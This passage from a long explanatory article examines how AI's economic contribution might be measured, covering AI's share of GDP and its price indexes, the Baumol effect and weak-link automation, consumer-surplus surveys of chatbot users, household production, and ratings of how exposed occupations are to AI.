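where the terms are computing for research and training, AI services, electricity, and labor. Almost nobody outside the companies knows how much computing goes to training, so the authors assume half. They value AI services at 1.5 times the cost of the computing behind them. That includes free answers, so nobody actually received the full $164 billion.

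American GDP was around $31 trillion in 2025, so the island's output equaled about 0.8% of it. Most of that output would not show up in official GDP as AI output, because firms use AI mainly as an intermediate input.

The real growth rate depends on a price index. Korinek and McKelvey use prices from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among models. They group models into tiers by their scores on standard tests, record the lowest price per token in each tier every month, and link the month-to-month changes into one series. A new top tier joins the series only in its second month, because in its first month it has no earlier price to compare with. Prices per token fell about 35-fold a year, or 97%. Answers also became 2.2 times as long each year, so the price of a comparable answer fell about 16-fold a year, or 94%.

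Spending on computing to answer users grew 2.4-fold a year. Each dollar bought 16 times as much output as the year before, so the output of answers grew about 39-fold a year. The estimate for training is based on the assumption that better methods made each unit of computing three times as effective each year. Combining answers and training gives an estimated real growth in AI GDP of about 2,600% a year in both 2024 and 2025.

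This price index falls far faster than the one in the BEA paper. Over three years, AI content becomes about 5 times cheaper if its price falls 41% a year, and more than 4,000 times cheaper if it falls 94% a year. The two indexes cover somewhat different products, but that can't explain much of the gap. Economists haven't agreed on what counts as an AI answer of constant quality.

### Why $31 trillion isn't the size of the AI economy

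Korinek and McKelvey's table also gives real AI GDP for 2025 as $31 trillion in 2023 dollars. That is about the size of the whole American economy, but the match is a coincidence and doesn't mean that AI produces as much as everyone in the country.

Suppose a baker sold 100 loaves at $5 each in 2023, for $500. By 2025 the price has fallen to 4 cents, and she sells about 74,400 loaves for a total of $3,000. In 2023 dollars her output is $372,000, because the calculation values every loaf at the old price. But nobody paid that amount, and people would not have bought 74,400 loaves at $5. At 4 cents, they buy bread for low-value uses such as feeding ducks. These proportions match AI GDP, in which spending grew 6-fold in two years, prices fell about 124-fold and real output grew about 744-fold. The right figure for comparing the bakery with the rest of the economy in 2025 is $3,000, and the equivalent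 figure for AI is $251 billion.

The authors also estimate how much growth official GDP could be missing. If all the quality gains passed straight into final products, American growth would have been higher by 2 percentage points in 2024 and 4 points in 2025. A rough calculation shows where such figures come from. AI GDP was about 0.15% of American GDP in 2023, and its real output then grew 27-fold. At 2023 prices, that adds nearly 4 points to the growth of the whole economy. At 2024 prices, AI output was so cheap that it adds only about 0.3. A Fisher index, the kind that the BEA uses for GDP, takes the geometric mean of the two calculations, which gives about 2 points. (The same method gives about 5 for 2025, a little above their figure.)

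These are upper bounds, and probably very loose ones. A 16-fold drop in the price of translation doesn't make the carpenter's tables 16 times better. Korinek and McKelvey don't claim that such errors change the headline growth figures much today. They are more worried about what happens if AI keeps improving.

Price indexes work best for products that change little from year to year. Diane Coyle, a Cambridge economist who studies how to measure the digital economy, and Poquiz doubt that anyone can define a stable unit for what AI produces, which is a problem for any index of this kind. They ask what the unit of a song would be, and whether an AI song should count for as much as one by Taylor Swift. A tier of test scores has the same weakness. If the 2023 models already translated the bank's letter perfectly well, a model with higher scores doesn't make the letter more useful to the woman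 who got it.

Korinek and McKelvey accept that the link between test scores and economic value is uncertain, and that people use powerful models for simple jobs. They answer that growth would still be extraordinary even if they had somewhat overstated the quality gains, and that their measure should supplement GDP. They are right about growth, since the output of answers would still have grown 19-fold a year if the amount each dollar bought had grown 8-fold a year instead of 16-fold. But a growth rate doesn't give the starting level. A thousandfold increase in AI output would bring full automation if AI started at 0.1% of human work, but would bring it to only 1% if it started at 0.001%.

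Coyle and Poquiz would rather statistical agencies collect data on the tasks people do, the technology they use and how long each task takes. They compare AI to the steam engine. If national accounts had existed in the steam age, they would have shown more steam engines and more cotton cloth, but not the change from cottage work to factories.

### Why cheap work takes up less of the budget

Even if statisticians had perfect price indexes and counted every free answer, the share of spending that goes to automated tasks could still be a poor guide to how much work AI does, because people often spend less in total on something that has become cheap. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that a string quartet needs as many musicians as ever, while a factory needs fewer and fewer workers for the same output. Factory goods therefore get cheaper relative to concerts, and concerts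 can take a growing share of the budget of someone who buys both, which economists call the Baumol effect.

How far it goes depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If the price of some tasks falls by 1% relative to others, buyers increase the relative quantity of those tasks by σ percent. With a constant σ, economists speak of CES, for constant elasticity of substitution. If tasks with a share *s* of spending become *k* times cheaper, their new share is

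$$s' = \frac{s\,k^{\sigma-1}}{s\,k^{\sigma-1} + 1 - s}$$

Bontadini and colleagues use an equivalent equation to look for signs of AI's spread in data on how income divides between capital and labor.

Suppose AI takes over tasks that account for 20% of spending and makes them 100 times cheaper. If σ is 0.5, then *k* to the power σ − 1 is 0.1, and the new share is 0.02 divided by 0.82, or 2.4%. Total output also changes, by a factor of

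$$\frac{Y'}{Y} = \left(s\,k^{\sigma-1} + 1 - s\right)^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

provided that the people who used to do those tasks find work on the others. (When σ is exactly 1, the factor is *k* to the power *s*.)

| Elasticity σ | Automated tasks' new share of spending | Their quantity relative to other tasks | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4% | 10 times as much | 1.5 times as much |
| 1 | 20% | 100 times as much | 2.5 times as much |
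| 2 | 96% | 10,000 times as much | 21 times as much |

AI has taken over the same 20% of work in every row, but its share of spending ranges from 2.4% to 96%. Davidson's fixed 2020 weights avoid this problem. Growth is a better indicator than the spending share because output rises in all three rows. In the first row it rises by 49%, which is about 8% a year if the change takes five years but only 2% a year if it takes twenty. Economists would easily notice growth of 8% a year, but they could argue for a long time about what caused growth of 2%.

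The right value of σ for AI is uncertain. Korinek and McKelvey's figures, taken at face value, imply about 1.35, because AI's share of the economy grew more than fivefold in two years while its price fell 124-fold. But the formula doesn't account for the new tasks AI became able to do in those years, or for companies' heavy spending on training models in the hope of later sales. Total spending on AI can keep growing as long as AI becomes able to do more tasks, even if spending on each automated task shrinks.

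### Weak links

When σ is below 1, the tasks that AI can't do limit total output. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks weak links. In their model, machines and people are perfect substitutes within a task, but no amount of one task can make up for the lack of another. For example, a hospital with unlimited free diagnosis still needs someone to perform surgery.

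In the CES example with σ at 0.5, making 5% of tasks completely free would raise output by at most 11%, and making 20% free would raise it by at most 56%. With 50% of tasks free, output could at most quadruple, and with 80% it could rise at most 25-fold. GDP is therefore least sensitive when few tasks are free, which is the range where people most want to know how far AI has come.

The timing also makes automation hard to see in GDP. Firms in the model switch a task from people to machines when the machines become slightly cheaper. The two then cost about the same, so the switch itself produces no growth. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving faster than people. AI could therefore take over a large number of tasks in a year and barely raise that year's GDP.

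Jones and Tonetti estimate that total factor productivity, which is output relative to labor and capital combined, would have barely grown in American businesses between 1950 and 2023 if no more tasks had been automated after 1950. Machines would have kept improving at the tasks they already did, but the remaining tasks would have limited output.

In their model, growth speeds up for at least the next 75 years, though slowly at first. Output is 4% higher by 2040 than it would be without the acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060. Four percent over twenty years is about 0.2 percentage points a year, far too little to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. They ran three versions of the model. One ends in explosive growth, and in another growth eventually slows because some tasks always need people. Output per person over the next 75 years is similar in all three, so for a long time GDP would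 be of little help in telling which future was coming.

Jones and Tonetti's numbers are less reliable than the mechanism they describe. They estimated how many tasks each industry had automated by asking ChatGPT, and they warn that this is the weakest part of their work and that the results may change. They also base their projections on the pace of past automation. Korinek and McKelvey expect AI to be different because people were still needed to use earlier technologies, such as computer chips and the internet, while AI may replace those people. If AI could eventually do every task, there would be no weak links left.

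### What the accounts show now

AI is most visible in the national accounts as spending on construction and equipment. Americans are spending about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on data centers, computers and communications equipment. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), by the economist Jason Furman, estimates that it had raised GDP by only about 0.3%.

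The main reason is imports. If a company buys a $100,000 server from abroad, investment and imports both rise by $100,000, and GDP doesn't change. Furman assumes that 75% of the extra spending goes on imports, with a share of about 90% for computers and 10% for construction. The boom in AI companies' shares has also made people richer and more willing to spend. With that included, the effect is about 0.6% of GDP. Both figures come from a simulation with the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy, in which higher interest rates offset part of the boost.

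Neither figure measures work done by AI, since a data center would add just as much to investment if nobody ever switched it on.

AI's work should show up in productivity. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). But quarterly figures vary a lot. Growth over the full year was 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, so the other three quarters averaged about 1.6%.

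Economists haven't found much effect from AI in these figures. Furman sees signs of a productivity gain but calls them "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues also conclude that the effect is small so far, and attribute most of the recent pickup in productivity to causes that predate generative AI. Soto and colleagues compared industries by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance, information and professional services, but the trends in all the groups have been fairly consistent over time, so AI probably doesn't explain the difference. The BEA's *Early Estimates* is more positive. Its main model links AI to higher productivity, but the result weakens under different assumptions about when AI became widespread.

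Productivity growth puts a rough upper limit on how much existing work AI has taken over. Suppose AI had taken over 15% of American work in the past three years, as the lowest price ratios in the revenue calculation might suggest. If businesses then produced the same output with 15% fewer hours of human work, output per hour would have risen by about 18%, or more than 5% a year from AI alone, which is hard to reconcile with growth of 2.1% from all causes. Counting the free content that GDP leaves out wouldn't explain the difference, since Nakamura and colleagues estimate that it would add only 0.18 points a year to growth in total factor productivity. The limit would be higher if price indexes are missing large improvements in services, or if workers are keeping the time they save for themselves. It also doesn't apply to work that nobody would have paid a person to do, or to tasks that AI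 could do but firms haven't yet given it.

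## Consumer surplus surveys

When someone uses a free chatbot at home, GDP doesn't change and AI companies earn nothing. Economists can still estimate the chatbot's consumer surplus, the value people get from it beyond what they pay, by asking users how much money they would want in return for giving it up. The woman in Ohio would have paid at most $15 to have her letter translated, so her surplus is $15 if the chatbot is free and $12 if it charges her $3.

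Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues estimated in *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026) that in March 2026 Americans were getting $172 billion a year in consumer surplus from AI tools, which most people use free. The total depends heavily on a small number of people who value AI very highly, and it includes the value of entertainment and companionship as well as work.

### One offer per person

The researchers surveyed American AI users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They kept 1,491 responses from July 2025 and 1,908 from March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, for one month in exchange for one amount of money, chosen at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500.

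The smallest payment for which someone would say yes is their willingness to accept, or WTA. A single answer reveals little about it, since a person who turns down $50 might want $51 or $5,000. But with around 270 people seeing each amount in the second survey, the share who refuse can be plotted against the size of the offer. The researchers fit a logit curve, a standard curve for yes-or-no answers, in which the chance that someone accepts an offer of *p* dollars is

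$$A(p) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha + \beta \ln p)}}$$

Here α and β are the two numbers that make the curve fit the answers best. Half of users accept when *p* equals $e^{-\alpha/\beta}$, which is the median WTA. The mean is the area under the curve of refusals:

$$\text{mean WTA} = \int_0^{500} \left[1 - A(p)\right] dp$$

An example with three users, whose lowest acceptable offers are $5, $20 and $95, shows why the area gives the mean. All three refuse any offer below $5, two refuse offers between $5 and $20, and one refuses offers between $20 and $95. The area is 5 × 1 + 15 × ⅔ + 75 × ⅓, or $40, which is the average of the three amounts.

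The yearly surplus is the mean multiplied by the number of users and by 12 months. The number of users is the AI adoption rate from a separate national survey multiplied by the population aged 18 to 64.

| Survey | Mean WTA per month | Median WTA per month | Users | Surplus per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $98 | $3.39 | 98.8 million | $116 billion |
| March 2026 | $124.50 | $11.48 | 115.3 million | $172 billion |

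A third survey, in July 2026, raised the total to $183 billion, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's results page, *What is generative AI worth?* The average user's valuation fell slightly between March and July, so all of the increase came from new users. There must have been at least 122 million users by then.

These totals don't include what people pay for AI. If a subscriber pays $20 a month for a chatbot that is worth $60 to her, she should accept $40 to give it up, because she also saves the $20.

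The researchers ask how much money people would accept to lose AI, not how much they would pay to get it, because users already have access. A meta-analysis by Tunçel and Hammitt, which Rotteveel et al. cite, found that willingness to accept was on average 3.28 times willingness to pay for the same thing. If that ratio held for AI, measuring willingness to pay instead would reduce the $172 billion estimate to about $52 billion.

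### The people who refuse $500

The median AI user in March 2026 would have given up every AI tool for a month for about $11. If all users valued AI at that amount, the yearly surplus would be $16 billion. The total should be calculated from the mean, which is more than ten times the median because some users would want far more than $11.

The survey doesn't show whether a person who turns down $500 would want $600 or $60,000, and the calculation stops at $500. On a logit curve with the reported median and mean, nearly half of the $124.50 comes from the range between $200 and $500. Stopping at $200 would cut the yearly total to about $90 billion, and continuing to $1,000 would raise it to about $280 billion. The curve falls so slowly that without a limit the area under it would be infinite.

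The curve also fits poorly at the top. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that 12% of respondents refused $500, but a logit curve with their median and mean predicts 17% or 18%. A logit curve fitted to the median and the 12% figure would have a mean of about $100, for a total of about $138 billion. If the researchers used the seven amounts equally often, only about 33 people refused $500.

They call the $500 limit conservative because it leaves out anything users would want above that amount. The limit alone does lower the estimate, but the poor fit at the top raises it.

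### How much the surplus grew

The growth from $116 billion to $172 billion is less certain than the size of the total. The paper says the number of users grew by 21%, but its table implies 17%. The 21% figure may be left over from an earlier draft, because Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) gives the earlier total as $112 billion. At $98 a month, that total implies about 95 million users, and growth from 95 million to 115 million is 21%. The paper also gives two medians for 2025, $3.39 and $2.27, so the median valuation rose either 3.4-fold or fivefold.

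The adoption figures don't match the survey dates either. For July 2025, the researchers used the February figure, when 48% of adults were using AI. By August, 55% were. With the August figure, the 2025 surplus would be $133 billion, and growth to March 2026 would be 29% instead of 48%.

Even the $98 may not be comparable with the later $124.50. *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, a set of slides by Collis, one of the paper's authors, presents $98 as the result of a survey of 2,000 people at the end of 2024, in which the highest offer was $400. Joining the shares of people who refused each offer into a curve gives an area under it of about $98 and a median of $3.39, the same values the paper reports for July 2025. The earlier mean therefore seems to come from a curve that stops at $400, and the later one from a curve that stops at $500. If the March 2026 curve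 also stopped at $400, its mean would be about $106, a rise of 8% or 9% instead of 27%.

Collis and Brynjolfsson's first public estimate, a surplus of $97 billion for 2024, is based on the same $98, multiplied across 82.3 million users. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* quotes the estimate from their newspaper article. AI use has clearly spread since then, but there is only weak evidence that the average user values it much more.

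### Imaginary offers

Nobody in these surveys was paid or lost access to AI. People may answer carelessly when nothing is at stake, and it isn't clear whether that would raise or lower the result. They can easily accept an imaginary $20 to give up a chatbot for a month, but going without it might be harder than they expect.

*GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, 2025) describes a study in which 40,000 people in 13 countries chose whether to give up Facebook for money, with a 1 in 50 chance that their choice would become real. About 800 were selected, and 400 of them deactivated their accounts for a total of $20,000. Collis reports that people valued Facebook 3.5 times as highly when the offer was real as when it was hypothetical. But so large a gap may be unusual. *The Extent of Hypothetical Bias in Willingness to Accept* (2021) reviewed 86 comparisons from 21 studies, and most of them showed little or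 no difference. A real-stakes test for AI would be harder to run, because researchers would have to check that people stayed off every chatbot, not just one.

Results from the same research group vary more than hypothetical answers alone would explain. In surveys from December 2024 and March 2025, Brynjolfsson found a median of $25 a month for giving up ChatGPT alone, about the same as for giving up bananas or visits to museums. The median for giving up all AI tools should be at least as high, but it was $3.39 in the larger early survey and $0.52 in a survey of 502 people in December 2024. Brynjolfsson called the $25 result very preliminary, but the range suggests that many people have no settled idea of what AI is worth to them.

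People who answer online surveys also spend more time on computers than most, which probably makes them heavier users of AI. How often people use AI predicts their valuation better than anything else in the survey, and regular users' median valuation was $36.90 a month higher than infrequent users'. On the other hand, people who fill in questionnaires for small payments may be unusually willing to take $10. The total also leaves out AI users over 64.

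### GDP-B and the innovators' share

The surveys are part of a larger project to supplement GDP with a measure called GDP-B, in which the B stands for benefits. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023), in *GDP-B*, define a person's total income as

$$T = pq + wz$$

where *p* and *q* are the prices and quantities of ordinary goods, *z* is the quantity of a free good, such as months of access to Facebook, and *w* is what the user would accept to give up one unit of it. Growth in GDP-B is the growth of *T* after inflation. Before a free product exists, *z* is zero, so its arrival counts as growth.

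By this measure, Facebook added between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth from 2004 to 2017. If the Stanford totals for AI are right, including them would have raised growth by about 0.2 points in the year to July 2026, since the surplus rose by $67 billion in an economy of about $30 trillion.

Some of that would be double counting. Nearly half of the people in the March survey use AI in their jobs. A freelance designer who would lose $200 of income without AI would want at least $200 to give it up, and GDP already includes that income.

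Surplus can also rise at someone else's expense. In Brynjolfsson's example, GDP fell and consumer surplus rose when readers moved from *Britannica* to Wikipedia, but part of the gain was money that the publisher no longer received. Similarly, if the woman in Ohio would otherwise have hired the translator, she gains $60 and the translator loses $60. If she would otherwise have left the letter unread, nobody loses anything and her $15 is all new value. The survey counts both gains as surplus, although AI replaced paid work only in the first case.

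Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the $172 billion with AI revenue of $14.2 billion, which they describe as the worldwide consumer revenue of four large companies. That figure comes from a forecast by the research firm Gartner (2025) of all spending on generative AI models in 2025, including spending by organizations. A year later, Gartner (2026) put the 2025 total at $13.0 billion and forecast $28.3 billion for 2026. Even the 2026 forecast is far below the two largest developers' revenue, so Gartner must be defining this spending narrowly.

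A rough alternative is to assume that consumers still provide 60% of OpenAI's revenue, as they did at the start of 2026. At the latest run rate, that would be $30 billion a year worldwide, and the $183 billion surplus is about six times that. Counting other companies' subscriptions would lower the ratio, and excluding OpenAI's foreign customers would raise it. The surplus probably exceeds what American consumers pay, but the factor of twelve in the original comparison means little.

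The researchers also say their result is consistent with Nordhaus (2004), *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, which studied how much of the gain from new technology goes to the companies that develop it. Nordhaus used data from 1948 to 2001 to examine whether profit margins in American business were higher when productivity grew faster. His central estimate was that innovators keep about 7% of the gain in the first year, and he assumed that imitation and competition then erode their share by about 20% a year. If an invention saves the economy $100 a year, the inventor makes an extra $7 at first and less than $1 a year after a decade. He estimated that innovators keep about 2.2% of the total value over the long run, with a range of 1.3% to 3.3%.

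Nordhaus counted only profits above the normal return on investment, so his 2.2% can't be compared with revenue as a share of surplus. Collis uses revenue, comparing $7 billion of it with $97 billion of surplus to conclude that 93% of the gains in 2024 went to consumers. By Nordhaus's definition, OpenAI's share of the gains has so far been negative, because its operating losses exceed its revenue. Nordhaus's study gives a good reason not to judge a technology by its developers' profits, but the gains he measured include every benefit of cheaper production, not only those from replacing human work.

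### Unpaid work and leisure

Respondents to the Stanford question give a single price for everything they do with AI in a month, including translating a letter, working on a tax form, role-playing for an hour and having a conversation during a sleepless night. Asking about all AI tools together makes sense for measuring surplus, because a person who has both ChatGPT and Gemini would hardly miss one if they still had the other. But researchers can't tell from the answer which tool or task the money is for.

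Economists who study unpaid work have a test for separating it from leisure. *AI, household time, and productivity* (Coyle, Codreanu and Turrell, 2026), an article for Cambridge's Bennett School, calls this test the "third-party criterion". An activity is production if you could in principle pay someone else to do it, and leisure if you couldn't. You can pay an accountant to fill in your tax form or a cook to plan your meals, but you can't pay anyone to enjoy a film for you. Economists call it household production when people do this kind of work for themselves.

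Schoolwork is a harder case because a student can pay someone to write an essay but not to learn what writing it would have taught. Daepp and Slaughter (2026) sorted conversations with Microsoft's free chatbot by purpose in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* and gave schooling its own category. They defined household production as tasks that market services could replace, which is close to the third-party criterion. Even with written definitions, two people labeling the same conversations agreed only about 70% of the time.

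The surplus can be split very roughly by what people use chatbots for. According to PPC Land, Google's data for April 2026 put 13.5% of conversations under paid work and 21% under household activities, purchases, and professional and personal care services. If value were proportional to the number of conversations, about $25 billion of the $183 billion would come from paid work and $38 billion from household production. The rest would come mostly from leisure, education and personal care.

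Value surely isn't proportional to the number of conversations. *LifeVal* (2026), a test of AI on everyday consumer tasks, similarly points out that people spend little time choosing health insurance or preparing their taxes, but mistakes can be very expensive. Multiplying hours by wages therefore works badly for these tasks, although it works reasonably well for paid jobs.

Another approach is to value the time that AI saves. Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026), in *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, calculate that if AI saved Americans an average of 30 minutes of household work a week, the saving would be worth about $100 billion a year. With roughly 270 million adults, that values each hour saved at about $14. But the 30 minutes is an assumption, since Google's records cover what people asked and not whether the answers saved them time.

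In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) tried to measure the effect using browsing records from the home computers of more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. People who choose to use ChatGPT differ from those who don't, so the researchers predicted which households would adopt it based on how much of their browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, was on sites whose functions a chatbot could take over. They then compared how browsing changed.

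Households used ChatGPT mostly around productive activities, such as looking for jobs or information. Adoption didn't change the time they spent on productive browsing, but it greatly increased leisure browsing. Blank and colleagues use a model of how people divide their time to infer that AI made productive online tasks 76% to 176% more efficient. At that rate, a task that used to take an hour would take between 22 and 34 minutes.

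Productive browsing didn't fall, so the data don't directly show that AI freed up any time. The estimated rise in leisure browsing, about 4.5-fold, seems far too large for a chatbot to have caused. The records also leave out phones and everything people do away from a screen. The study is still useful because it measures what people did instead of asking them to price it.

AI can also move work from businesses into homes, as when people stop paying accountants and fill in their own tax forms with a chatbot's help. Coyle and colleagues note that this shift may even make official productivity appear to fall. Eight categories of services that households could partly provide for themselves, including childcare, home healthcare and food services, grew from about 11% of American employment outside farming in 1990 to 15.7% in 2025. Much of that work is physical, so a chatbot can't do most of it,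 but it can help with the planning and paperwork.

Unpaid work has no weight on Davidson's scale, so a meal plan that AI writes in place of a parent can pass the third-party test without moving AI up the scale. Counting such work consistently would require including the value of all household production in the total. Otherwise AI would get credit for work that was never counted when people did it.

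### The surplus as a share of pay

Axios (2026) uses a figure of about $30 trillion for the American economy. If Davidson's assumption that workers earn half of output applies, they earn about $15 trillion. The $183 billion of surplus is 1.2% of that, or 0.4% if only the rough shares for paid work and household production are counted.

The surplus includes the value of leisure, which nobody was paid to provide. For example, a person might want $200 to give up a chatbot that they use only for games. The estimate also depends on answers to hypothetical questions and a poorly fitted curve, so it does not show that AI can do at least 1.2% of American work.

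The 1.2% figure could also be too low. When someone could have hired a person to do the same job equally well, the surplus from using AI is at most what that person would have charged, and often much less. The woman in Ohio, for example, got only $15 of surplus from a $60 translation. The survey also leaves out people who don't use AI and tasks that AI could do but nobody has yet given it.

Employees' answers leave out most of what their employers gain. People in the March survey estimated that AI supported about 20% of their work on average. For someone who earns $5,000 a month, that is $1,000 worth of work, but the average user would have given up AI for $124.50. This is partly because "supported" can mean very little, such as having AI check one paragraph of a report. But even if AI wrote the whole report, an employee on a fixed salary would earn the same without it, so they might give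 it up for a small payment.

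## Task exposure ratings

To rate exposure, researchers take a list of the tasks people do at work and judge whether AI could do each one or greatly speed it up. The ratings don't depend on what people pay for AI or how much money they would accept to give it up. A translator's tasks get the same rating whether a chatbot translates letters for free or charges $60 for each. Slow adoption doesn't distort the ratings either, so exposure comes closer than revenue, GDP or consumer surplus to measuring how much work AI can do.

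Raters usually judge a written description of a task without trying AI on it, which weakens their ratings. Estimates of how much American work is exposed range from 11.7% to 56%, and two economists got 20% and 40% from the same set of ratings.

### Rating an online merchant

Most exposure studies start from O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. It describes about 900 occupations and lists around 20 tasks for each, along with survey data on how people do the work.

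Researchers estimated exposure to AI before chatbots became popular, for example by comparing the text of patents with task descriptions. Most now use the method from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a study led by OpenAI researchers and published in final form in 2024. Under this method, a task is exposed if a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, would at least halve the time a person needs for it without lowering the quality. Quality counts as equal if the recipient wouldn't notice or care that AI had helped.

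Online merchants are one of O*NET's occupations. The rule might rate three of their tasks like this:

| Task | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writing product descriptions for the shop's website | E1, direct exposure | A chatbot can draft one in seconds, and the merchant only has to check it |
| Emailing customers to confirm that orders have shipped | E2, exposure with added software | A chatbot can write the email, but it needs a link to the order records to know what has shipped |
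| Packing the goods | E0, no exposure | A language model only produces text |

(A further category, E3, covers tasks that need AI to handle images. Eloundou and colleagues combine it with E2 in their results.)

The email is a debatable case, since online shops have sent such messages automatically for years. Eloundou and colleagues report that both their human raters and GPT-4 tended to have trouble rating tasks that existing technology can automate.

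An occupation's exposure is a weighted average of its task scores:

$$\text{exposure} = \sum_i w_i\, s_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of task *i*, and the weights add up to 1. The score $s_i$ is 1 for an E1 task, 0 for an E0 task and δ for an E2 task. Eloundou and colleagues set δ at ½ in their main measure because someone still has to invest in the added software. With equal weights, the merchant's exposure is 0.5. It would be 0.33 if δ were 0 and 0.67 if δ were 1.

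How tasks are weighted matters just as much. If the merchant spends 10% of the day on descriptions, 20% on emails and 70% on packing, exposure falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Eloundou and colleagues give tasks that O*NET calls "core" twice the weight of supplemental ones, but they don't weight tasks by time. They acknowledge that barbers get surprisingly high exposure scores. To get a national figure, researchers weight each occupation by its employment or its total pay.

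The human raters were the study's authors and contractors who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models. They had in mind the GPT-3.5 models then available through ChatGPT, though the authors had also seen what GPT-4 could do. An early version of GPT-4 also rated the tasks. The rule described a model that could take in about 2,000 words of text but could not see images, run code or operate other programs.

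About 15% of tasks were E1, and adding E2 raised the share to 47% according to the human raters and 56% according to GPT-4. About 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. Both of these often-quoted figures give E2 tasks half weight. In the human ratings, 3% of workers had more than half of their tasks exposed when only E1 tasks were counted, and up to 49% did when E2 tasks were counted in full.

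### Later estimates

Eloundou and colleagues published a second set of ratings that sorts tasks into five categories by how much of each task AI could do: none, less than 50%, 50–90%, 90–99% or all. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Penn Wharton Budget Model, September 2025), Arnon uses these ratings to estimate that about 42% of American jobs and 40% of labor income are exposed. The exposed share of tasks ranges from 2.6% in cleaning and grounds maintenance to 75.5% in office and administrative support.

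The economist Daron Acemoglu had calculated 20% from the same ratings a year earlier. Eloundou and colleagues had assigned scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 to the five categories to make comparisons easier. According to Arnon, Acemoglu took 0.5 to mean that AI could do exactly half of a task. He counted only tasks where AI could do more than half the work, so he left out the 50–90% category. Arnon gives those tasks a weight of 0.7, the middle of the range, and gives the next category 0.95, compared with Acemoglu's 0.75. For an occupation with one task in each of the top three categories, Arnon's weights give an exposure of 0.88 and Acemoglu's give 0.58. Arnon's reading fits the original definitions better, but the doubling from 20% to 40% comes from reinterpreting the scores, not from any change in what AI can do.

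Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026), in *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, a working paper from George Washington University, separately assess how much judgment a task needs, how much physical action it needs, and whether laws or professional standards stop people from using AI for it, rather than combining these in a single score. They also split O*NET's tasks into smaller activities. This separates diagnosing a faulty heating system, which takes judgment but no physical work, from repairing it, which is physical and takes less judgment. They had three AI models rate 23,850 activities and weighted the activities by hours worked.

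About 94% of working time goes to activities that need no more than "contextual judgment", which is rated as within AI's reach. Only 44.7% remains after excluding everything that involves the physical world, and 40.2% after also excluding work restricted by professional standards or law. Regulation removes so little because the ratings exclude work only when a rule stops a licensed professional from using AI, not when it just stops AI from replacing the professional. For example, a doctor who uses AI to help read a scan still makes the diagnosis, so a rule that only doctors may diagnose doesn't exclude that work.

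The 40.2% figure depends heavily on what counts as within AI's reach. The paper's abstract describes this work as within "current" reach, but a later timetable puts it about a year away. The paper dates from March 2026, so that year is nearly over. The timetable's figure for "now" is 16.2%, which covers only activities with a fixed procedure. The AI raters disagreed most about the line between procedure and judgment, which they disputed for 18% of all activities.

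In *The Iceberg Index*, an MIT-led study, Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) cataloged more than 13,000 existing AI tools, used a language model to infer from each tool's description which skills it could perform, and had people review the results. The tools cover 11.7% of American work, weighted by pay, or about $1.2 trillion a year. The researchers assume that a tool with a skill in one occupation has the same skill in every other, which raises the estimate. They also leave out anything AI models could do that nobody has yet built into a product, which lowers it.

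| Study | What the raters judge | Raters | Weighting | Share exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues | Whether a language model would halve the time for a task | People familiar with AI, and GPT-4 | All tasks equally | 15%, or 47–56% with added software |
| Arnon | How much of a task AI could do | Reuses ratings from Eloundou and colleagues | Pay | 40% |
| Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga | Judgment, physical action and legal limits | Three AI models | Hours worked | 40.2%, or 94% before physical and legal limits |
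| Chopra and colleagues | Which skills existing AI tools have | A language model, with human review | Pay | 11.7% |

### Credit for software that nobody has built

In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) updated the rating rule for AI that can browse the web and use ordinary office programs, then had seven AI models rate every O*NET task again. Most of the new raters put more tasks in E1 than GPT-4 had in 2023. After reading news and research about what AI can do, the new raters put far fewer tasks in the group that needs added software or the ability to handle images, at 12–24% compared with GPT-4's 41.4%.

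They then varied δ, the score for those tasks. With the 2023 ratings, 5.5 million American workers (4%) are in occupations with exposure above 0.5 if δ is 0, 36.2 million (28%) if it is ½, and 74.1 million (57%) if it is 1. The cutoff exaggerates the effect, because an occupation that moves from 0.49 to 0.51 adds all of its workers at once. As δ goes from 0 to 1, the number of workers above the cutoff rises about thirteenfold, while GPT-4's average exposure across all tasks rises about fourfold.

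Davidson's scale of AI capacity leaves less room for choice in setting δ than "exposure" in general does. By his test, an E2 task should count in full if organizations could profitably build the missing software within a year, and not at all otherwise. Researchers could investigate this task by task, and some of the software that raters had to imagine in 2023 is now on sale. Mouchel and colleagues say that no data can settle the right value of δ, which may be true of exposure in general.

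### AI raters

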